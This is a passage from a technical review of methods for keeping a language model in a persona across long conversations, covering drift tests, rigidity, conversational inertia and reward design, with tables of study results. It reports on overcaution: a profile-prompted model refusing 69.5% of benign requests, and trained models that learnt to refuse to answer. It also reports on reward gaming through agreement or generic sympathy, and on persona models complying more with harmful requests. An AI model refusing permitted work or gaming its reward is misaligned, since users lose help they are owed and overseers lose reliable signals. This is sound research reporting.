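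Training used conversations of 20 rounds and then 40, and testing used conversations of up to 60. The scores measure prompt-to-line consistency out of 100.

| Method | 10 rounds | 60 rounds | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0 | 60.0 | 22.0 |
| Multi-turn reinforcement learning | 86.0 | 74.0 | 12.0 |
| OSPD | 88.2 | 83.0 | 5.2 |

OSPD clearly declined least, but 60 rounds is only one and a half times the length of its longest training conversation. The researchers believe the 40-round conversations taught the model to recover from small lapses, but they did not test this by planting a lapse or training another version only on shorter conversations. A filter also rejected about 28% of the generated dialogues for poor consistency, so the model had little practice recovering from serious lapses.

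Another possible explanation is that OSPD stores details of the training characters in the model's weights, where they would be as available at round 60 as at round 10, however far back the prompt is. Such details would not help with a new character, so the test on unseen characters matters. OSPD's average on CharacterBench fell from 3.51 to 3.44 for new characters from familiar genres and to 3.32 for those from new genres. The losses are small, but the test did not measure how long the model could keep playing the new characters.

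### A test from 20 to 160 turns

Suppose a developer has trained a model on dialogues of up to 20 turns. The test could use 200 profiles from the training data and 200 new ones, with one 160-turn conversation per profile. In both groups, half of the conversations should cover topics from training and half new topics. For example, if Marta's training dialogues were about food and money, Rui could ask about his health.

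The developer should save a copy of each conversation at turns 20, 40, 80 and 160 and put the same questions to every copy. A score of 90% on one question has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points with 200 conversations and about 9 points with 40 conversations.

Luz de Araujo and colleagues used a similar method, cutting each dialogue at ten points and adding questions from existing tests. This way, one long dialogue can be used to ask hundreds of questions. They also generated every dialogue twice, with the user's messages in a different order each time, so that the effect of a difficult message near the end would not be mistaken for an effect of length.

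Their results suggest including harmful requests among the questions. At first, models playing characters complied with such requests more often than the same models without a persona, but they refused more often as they drifted out of character. Training that prevents drift could therefore also preserve the character's initial willingness to comply.

Padding can separate the effects of tokens, distance and turns. The table assumes 40 tokens per ordinary turn and leaves out the profile.

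| Condition | Turns | Total tokens | Tokens since the profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short conversation | 20 | 800 | 800 |
| Newspaper articles before the profile | 20 | 6,400 | 800 |
| The same articles in Rui's messages | 20 | 6,400 | 6,400 |
| Long conversation | 160 | 6,400 | 6,400 |

Each condition changes one main thing from the row above. If Marta's score falls when the articles come before her profile, the cause is probably the number of tokens. If it falls only when Rui sends the articles, distance is the more likely cause. If it falls only in the 160-turn conversation, the cause is probably the number of turns.

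The articles used as padding should not mention anyone's preferences, because such mentions could act as reminders. Zhao and colleagues found that models followed a user's first preference better when the user later stated others, even on different topics.

The developer should also run the test on the original model, with and without reminders, and on a control model trained on shortened versions of the same dialogues.

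For an ordinary assistant, 160 turns is already an extreme test. According to Luz de Araujo and colleagues, 100 rounds (200 turns) is longer than 99.99% of the real chatbot conversations in the WildChat dataset. Companion apps may need longer tests, so a developer should check how long their users' conversations last.

### Planting a lapse

To test recovery, the developer can make two copies of a conversation at turn 80 and change only Marta's latest line. In one copy she says, "My sister is coming on Sunday." In the other she says, "My flatmate is coming home soon." Both then continue for 20 turns with the same messages from Rui, including "Who are you having supper with tonight?" The difference in consistency at Marta's $k$th line after the change is

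$g_k = C_k^{\text{clean}} - C_k^{\text{lapse}}$

where $C$ is the share of lines that fit the profile, averaged over many such pairs of conversations. If $g_k$ starts at 0.30 and falls to 0.02 by the fifth line, the model has probably recovered. If it stays at 0.30, the flatmate has become part of the story. The developer should also look at the two scores separately, because the gap can close when the clean conversation gets worse.

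Marta may not have fully recovered even if she never mentions the flatmate again, because she may still accept that she has one when Rui asks, "What does your flatmate think?" A separate copy of the conversation should end with that question. Some other copies should contain a lapse in style, such as a cheerful list of tips, and others should contain ten lapses in a row instead of one, since a model that has drifted for a while will have many in its history.

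### Reading the curves

The recovery test also helps explain the scores at 160 turns. The developer can estimate $a$ from the first 20 turns and $b$ from how quickly the model recovers from a planted lapse, then use the formula for $s_n$ to predict the later scores. If the prediction for turn 160 is 0.90 and the real score is 0.88, the model is behaving much as it did at the trained length. A score of 0.70 would suggest that lapses become more frequent, or harder to recover from, as the conversation grows.

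The starting score and the rate of decline should be compared separately. If the original model falls from 0.80 at turn 20 to 0.60 at turn 160, and the trained model falls from 0.95 to 0.75, training has made Marta better at every length but has not slowed her drift. If the trained model instead falls to 0.60, it has lost its advantage by turn 160. A sharp drop soon after turn 20 suggests that the model learnt habits specific to 20-turn dialogues, and adding some longer ones to the training data would be a sensible next step.

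Comparing the curves for new profiles with those for the training profiles can reveal memorisation. If the curves for new profiles start lower but fall at the same rate, the model plays unfamiliar characters less well but maintains them for just as long. If they fall faster, some of the model's apparent generalisation to longer conversations probably came from memorising the training characters.

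When a model's score stays flat as conversations get longer, researchers need to test the model on the same questions without the profile or the conversation. When Guo and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite only their multiple-choice questions, it chose the right answer 56.3% of the time, compared with 25% expected from guessing. A score that depends on clues in the questions can stay flat at any length, even if the model has stopped using the profile.

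## Detecting and limiting rigidity

A model can keep its profile for 100 turns and still be a poor conversation partner. *Rigidity* is keeping to the profile when a good reply would bend or change. Its opposite, *responsiveness*, is fitting the reply to what the other speaker has just said, needs or has shown to be true. A consistency reward compares the reply only with the profile, so it cannot be used to distinguish a firm character from a rigid one.

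### Five forms of rigidity

In the examples below, Marta fits her profile and still fails Rui. The better replies keep her short, dry style.

| Form | Rui's message | Marta's rigid reply | A better reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reciting the profile | "Shall we try the new place by the river?" | "As a widow from Porto who eats no meat, yes." | "If they do beans." |
| Ignoring the user | "I lost my job this morning." | "My sister comes on Sunday. I cook beans." | "This morning? Come in. Sit." |
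| Repeating a phrase | "The doctor says it's nothing." | "That's life, Rui," for the fourth time that evening. | "Good. You looked grey last week." |
| Refusing a justified change | "Here is the signed order I told you about." | "It's still reckless. You'll lose the flat." | "Signed. Then I was wrong." |
| Putting the role before the task | "I've burnt my hand. What do I do?" | "My husband burnt his once. He moaned for a week." | "Cold tap. Twenty minutes. Go." |

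A reward for consistency alone does not penalize any of these replies, and it encourages some of them. Reciting the profile gets full marks. If the judge sees only single lines, ignoring Rui does too, and the fourth "That's life" scores as highly as the first.

Marta's change of mind about the business plan fares even worse if the judge cannot see the signed order, because her new opinion then looks exactly like the flattery that her profile forbids. The judge also gives no credit for the quality of advice about a burn, and good advice may sound like the default assistant, while the story about her husband sounds like Marta.

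These are predictions from the way the reward works. Direct measurements of rigidity in trained persona models are scarce.

### Quality ratings after consistency training

Abdulhai and colleagues concede that their method treats identity as static and may penalise justified shifts in tone or perspective. They had GPT-4o-mini rate the trained models' conversations for 18 qualities on a five-point scale, then converted the ratings to percentages. The table shows some of these percentages alongside the consistency scores after PPO.

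| Task | Consistency | Adaptivity | Understanding of partner | Informativeness | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual chat | 0.981 | 72% | 84% | 72% | 96% |
| Education | 0.994 | 75% | 75% | 55% | 90% |
| Mental health | 0.904 | 40% | 60% | 35% | 50% |

The patient model's 40% for adaptivity is what one would expect from a rigid model, but training may not be the cause. There is no rating from before training, and the original model may have been just as unadaptive. If consistency training simply traded adaptivity for consistency, the most consistent model should also be the least adaptive. Here the patient model is the lowest on both, although three different tasks are too few to rule out a trade-off.

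The rating may also penalise realistic role-play. A depressed or guarded patient should probably adapt slowly and volunteer little, so a convincing Henry would score badly for informativeness.

The sample was ten conversations for each task, but it may have been smaller. Ten ratings could not produce all of these figures under either usual way of converting a five-point scale to percentages. Four or five ratings fit the figures better.

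General instruction following barely changed. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a judge model compares answers with those of a reference model, the original Llama won 22.92% of comparisons. The trained model won 22.49% after correcting for answer length and 21.84% without the correction. This suggests that training had little effect on ordinary requests, but the benchmark would not detect whether a model playing a patient ignores the therapist.

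### Costs that come with the role

Giving a model a role has some drawbacks even before any training to keep it in that role. In *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026) took real requests in which users had given a chatbot a role, such as cardiologist, and wrote a second version of each without the role, keeping the same task and the same checkable instructions, such as a word limit or a forbidden word. A simulated user then extended each conversation to a total of three to five turns. The table shows how much adding the role changed the scores of four of the eight models, in percentage points.

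| Model | Following explicit instructions | Expert depth | Complete, usable procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −17.0 | −0.2 | −4.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | −20.1 | +7.7 | +10.2 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | −28.9 | +19.3 | +16.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −30.1 | +1.0 | +3.8 |

All eight models scored 17 to 30 points lower on following explicit instructions when given the role. Adjusting for reply length left the drop almost unchanged, so longer replies do not explain it. The drop was largest for instructions about a reply's content and smaller for those about its format. However, the role also improved expertise in most models.

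This study tested prompted roles, most of them professional, in models that had not been trained to keep them, so it cannot show what a consistency reward does. It does show why developers should test the model with and without the profile before this training. Otherwise they may blame the training for a problem that the role itself causes.

Training a model for role-play can also make it much worse at other tasks. The *KuaiRP Series Role-playing Models Technical Report* (2026) describes a version of Qwen3-8B that a games laboratory at the Chinese video company Kuaishou fine-tuned on role-play dialogues. After fine-tuning, the model's accuracy on a test of calling software tools fell from 24.8% to 12.5%, and its score for recognising when none of the available tools suited the request fell from 79.7% to 9.0%. Reinforcement learning did not reverse these losses.

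The laboratory then restarted from the original model and had it write its own replies and learn from the role-play model's probabilities. Tool-calling accuracy returned to 24.8%, and the role-play scores held up. Knowledge of the characters' fictional world fell from 34.3% to 9.5%, but a second round of training on questions about that world raised it to 32.9%. The original loss probably came from fine-tuning on narrow data. None of the training used a reward for consistency.

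### Conversational inertia

A model can also become rigid by copying its own earlier turns. The same copying that leads it to repeat lapses can lead it to repeat a successful phrase or keep a conclusion that the user has since corrected. This tendency is called *conversational inertia*, and two studies from 2026 train models to avoid it.

*Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (Wan, Cao et al., 2026) found an attention pattern that fits this explanation. When writing the tenth token of a reply, for example, a model attended unusually strongly to tokens near the tenth position in its earlier replies. As the conversation grew, it attended more to its own replies, while its attention to the user's messages stayed about the same.

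The training method *Context Preference Learning* needs no judge. At each step the model writes one response after reading a long history and another after reading only the recent part. DPO then trains it to prefer the second, on the assumption that a shorter history leaves less to copy. The table shows average scores on eight tasks, including mazes, online shopping and the puzzle game 2048.

| History available in the test | Qwen3-8B before | Qwen3-8B after | Llama 3.1 8B before | Llama 3.1 8B after |
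|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 54.4 | 59.0 | 48.3 | 47.9 |
| Last six rounds | 64.9 | 67.4 | 58.6 | 58.7 |
| Cleared to one round whenever it reaches twelve | 68.9 | 72.5 | 59.2 | 59.8 |

Training clearly helped Qwen but barely helped Llama. Clearing the history helped both models much more and needed no training. For a character, though, this would be drastic, because it would erase any mention of Marta's sister along with the repeated phrases, unless the software kept a list of what Marta had mentioned.

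The second study, *Breaking Contextual Inertia* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), concerns users who supply information in pieces or correct what they said earlier. GPT-4o, used to find the source of wrong final answers, traced 70 to 90% of them to the tested model's earlier replies. The final reply usually resembled the one before it, whether that one was good or bad.

Models tend to do better when they receive all the information in one message. The researchers' method, *RLSTA*, uses this in the reward:

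$R = R_v + \alpha R_s$

$R_v$ is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. $R_s$ is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the original model gives to the reply's tokens when given all the information at once. The weight $\alpha$ is small enough that a correct answer always scores above the group's average if some of the others are wrong. The table compares the percentage of maths problems solved with RLSTA and with ordinary GRPO.

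| Model | Added information: before | GRPO | RLSTA | Corrected information: before | GRPO | RLSTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 49.3 | 63.6 | 71.5 | 60.3 | 73.4 | 74.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 63.8 | 80.3 | 85.7 | 66.9 | 83.6 | 82.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 77.2 | 83.9 | 90.3 | 81.4 | 88.2 | 89.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 47.0 | 60.8 | 64.9 | 58.5 | 62.0 | 64.0 |

The gains carried over to coding problems, which were not in the training data. After training, the model still built on its earlier replies when they were good but copied bad ones less. Rewarding correct answers produced most of the improvement when the user corrected something, the case closest to Rui's signed order. The extra term changed the result by −1.4 to 2.0 points.

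Neither study tested personas. To adapt RLSTA for Marta, a developer would put her profile, everything Rui has established and the facts she has mentioned herself into one message. If the message left out the facts she had mentioned, the reward would favour replies that don't account for them. Training a model to copy itself less could also increase drift, because a history of in-character replies probably helps to hold a persona in place.

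### Adding responsiveness to the reward

A developer can give each reply a second score for how well it responds to the user. *MOA* (2025), a method for training role-play models, has GPT-4o score basic dialogue, persona knowledge, and style separately. Basic dialogue includes understanding what the user wants and staying coherent over several turns.

The developer then has to combine the scores. Suppose the profile of Tomás, an invented barman, says he jokes about everything, and a customer tells him, "My father died on Tuesday."

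| Tomás's reply | Consistency | Responsiveness |
|---|---|---|
| "So he finally got out of paying his tab." | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| "I'm sorry. This one's on me. What was he like?" | 0.7 | 0.9 |

If consistency has weight $w$ and responsiveness has the rest, the totals are

$1.0w + 0.2(1-w) = 0.2 + 0.8w$ for the joke, and $0.7w + 0.9(1-w) = 0.9 - 0.2w$ for the restrained reply.

The two replies score equally at $w = 0.7$, so the joke scores higher only when consistency carries more than 70% of the weight. That threshold depends on the judge grading consistency on a scale. If the judge gives yes-or-no verdicts and fails the restrained reply for containing no joke, that reply's consistency score drops from 0.7 to 0, and the joke scores higher whenever consistency carries more than 41% of the weight.

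GRPO magnifies small differences in score. At $w = 0.75$, the joke scores 0.80 and the other reply scores 0.75, but if these are the only two replies, their advantages are +1 and −1.

Taking the lower of the two scores avoids choosing a weight. The joke then gets 0.2 and the restrained reply 0.7. The drawback is that a reply with one mediocre score gets no credit for improving the other.

The best fix here is to change the profile. If it states that Tomás jokes about everything except a death, the restrained reply is fully consistent with it and the joke violates it, so the restrained reply scores higher at any weight.

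A model can exploit a responsiveness score too, most easily by agreeing with the user or offering generic sympathy. The judge should check whether the reply addresses what the user said, not whether the user would like it.

### Rewarding only relevant traits

With Peng and Shang's active constraints, the reward requires a trait only when it bears on the user's message, which removes one reason for Marta to mention Porto at dinner. The report on KuaiRP applies a related idea to the training data, using a filter that deletes from each dialogue's profile any statement that none of the character's replies reflect.

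The evidence for the filter is weak. On characters from the fictional world used in training, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 90.9 for character consistency with the filter and 89.2 without it, but scores varied by about two points between runs. The difference was 0.3 for the 4-billion-parameter model. Both models' scores for remembering the conversation were lower with the filter, though those scores varied even more.

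The filter could even encourage recitation. In the filtered data, every statement in the profile turns up in the dialogue, so the model gets no examples of a character with a trait that doesn't come up. A developer who uses such a filter should probably leave some unused statements in the profiles.

### Profiles that say when to change

*R²A* (Zhang, You and colleagues, 2026) tested a profile that gives both sides of each trait. The profile describes an accountable professional who asks for missing information but otherwise starts work, and who resists pressure and flattery but readily accepts better evidence. Two more traits cover impossible tasks and false premises in the same way.

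Putting this profile in the prompt helped Qwen3-8B on six of twelve tests and hurt it on the other six. The model became better at asking for missing information but worse at answering when it had enough. It also refused 69.5% of the requests in a test of excessive caution, up from 21.5%. The word "otherwise" in the profile evidently did not prevent these failures.

The researchers then trained the model in two stages. Supervised fine-tuning taught it who the professional is, when each principle applies and what good work looks like from start to finish. Next, GRPO rewarded it for choosing the behaviour the situation called for and gave a further reward for carrying that behaviour out well. The situations included contrasting cases, such as requests with and without enough information. The trained model received no profile in its prompt.

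| Version of Qwen3-8B | Asks when it should | Answers when it should |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 71.0% | 73.0% |
| With the profile in the prompt | 82.2% | 54.5% |
| GRPO only | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| Both stages | 85.1% | 77.3% |

The fully trained model beat the original on ten of the twelve tests, but it still refused 43.7% of the requests in the test of excessive caution, twice as many as the original. A larger model, Qwen3-14B, improved on eight of the twelve. None of the 165 prompt versions tested, which stressed the principles to different degrees, did as well as the trained model at both intervening when necessary and not intervening when it wasn't.

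The model in the third row was rewarded for the right behaviour but learned to always answer, even though its training data contained cases where it should have asked. Its two scores still average 50%, so a developer who watched only the average might miss this failure.

The same approach should work for Marta, although the study used a code of conduct rather than a character with a life story. Her profile would describe her as changing her mind about a plan if Rui shows her new evidence, and her training data would include conversations in which he has the signed order and others in which he only says he will get one.

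### Penalising repetition and stopping early

Repetition is the easiest form of rigidity to measure, because code can detect much of it. In the KuaiRP training, each sentence of a reply is compared with the character's earlier sentences by the pairs of adjacent letters they contain:

$J(a, b) = \frac{|G(a) \cap G(b)|}{|G(a) \cup G(b)|}$

$G(a)$ is the set of letter pairs in sentence $a$, so $J$ is the share of pairs in either sentence that occur in both. The diversity reward is 0 if $J$ is above 0.4 in any comparison, and 1 otherwise. The full reward is the lowest of the diversity, length and format scores, so a reply has to pass all three.

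The letter-pair check catches stock phrases but not a character who keeps rewording her profile. "I never touch meat" and "I never touch fish" share 10 of 18 letter pairs, so they score 0.56 and fail. "Meat is not for me" repeats the same fact as "I never touch meat" but shares only 3 of 23 letter pairs with it, so it scores 0.13 and passes.

| Model | Training stage | Diversity | Character consistency | Memory of the conversation |
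|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | Fine-tuning | 85.2 | 86.2 | 82.4 |
| 8 billion parameters | Fine-tuning and this reward | 94.9 | 86.0 | 80.5 |
| 4 billion parameters | Fine-tuning | 85.2 | 80.1 | 73.2 |
| 4 billion parameters | Fine-tuning and this reward | 93.4 | 81.2 | 67.5 |

Diversity rose by eight to ten points while character consistency barely changed, so replies can become more varied without weakening the persona. Memory scores fell in both models, possibly because a reply that recalls an earlier fact often repeats its wording, which the reward penalises. The reward had no term for consistency, so the experiment does not show what happens when a model is rewarded for both diversity and consistency.

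Another remedy is to stop training when the variety of the model's replies starts to fall, before it settles on a few safe phrases. MiniMax used early stopping for M2-her, and Meta checked its character models for templated replies. A developer can save copies of the model during training, have each copy answer the same prompts several times, and keep the last copy whose answers still varied. The entropy curve from the GRPO runs gives an earlier but less direct signal. Evidence that early stopping helps on its own is lacking, and it can only preserve variety that the model still has.

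### When firmness is the aim

For some uses, developers want a model that resists change. Abdulhai and colleagues wanted to stop simulated patients from recovering too fast, so a patient who adapts slowly could be a success by their standard.

The argument is stronger for values. If Marta praises the reckless plan the tenth time Rui asks, her honesty was worth little, because the tenth request gave no new reason. Models also tend to start out too pliable. *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) reports that Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy on trivia questions fell from 73.1% to 40.1% after it was told, "I don't think so. Are you sure?"

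These are good reasons to keep a character's condition or values fixed, but the character should still respond to the other speaker. A simulated patient can answer a kind remark with "You're good to say so. I still can't get out of bed" and remain just as depressed. Even the patient's condition should be able to improve if the therapy is good and lasts long enough. Otherwise, a counselling system that practises on such patients could wrongly learn that nothing it does makes a difference.

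### Examples of both resisting and accepting persuasion

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues trained models to hold a correct answer and give up a wrong one. They had two small models discuss trivia questions for up to four turns. At each turn, they gave the speaker different prompts to argue in different ways, or to be more accepting or more resistant, which produced a tree of alternative conversations. A reply's score was one point if its answer was right, plus the points of all the replies that followed from it. Two replies to the same message formed a preference pair if their scores differed.

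*Persuasion-balanced training* uses equal numbers of pairs that reward resisting persuasion and pairs that reward accepting it, first for supervised fine-tuning on the better replies and then for DPO. The researchers compared this with training on only one kind of pair. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 70B, averaged over three training runs.

| Training | Keeps a correct answer | Gives up a wrong answer |
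|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5% | 61.5% |
| Accepting only | 41.7% | 66.2% |
| Resisting only | 50.7% | 13.7% |
| Both | 80.4% | 68.7% |

Training only to resist almost eliminated the model's acceptance of corrections. It did not make the model more resistant on average, and in some runs the model learnt to refuse to answer. Balanced training gave the best results for both resistance and acceptance of corrections. The smaller Llama 3.1 8B also improved on both, while Mistral 7B kept more correct answers but gave up slightly fewer wrong ones than before training.

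Whether the trained model switched answers depended on how plausible it found its own answer and the alternative. The probabilities that the 8-billion-parameter version gave to the two answers predicted with 96% accuracy whether it would switch. How confident the other speaker sounded made no significant difference.

That rule is sensible for trivia but not for every persona. Marta's dislike of meat is neither correct nor incorrect, and a character who believes the moon landings were faked would soon give up the belief, because the model assigns the truth a higher probability. Preference pairs for a persona have to match the profile's description of what would change the character's mind.

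A good test uses the same balance. Each pair of cases shares a history and differs only in Rui's last message, where he either shows Marta the signed order or says his bank manager loves the plan. Suppose that before training, she changes her mind in 80% of the cases with the signed order and holds firm in 40% of the cases with the bank manager, and that after training the figures are 30% and 90%. The average is 60% both times, even though training has turned a pliable character into a rigid one.
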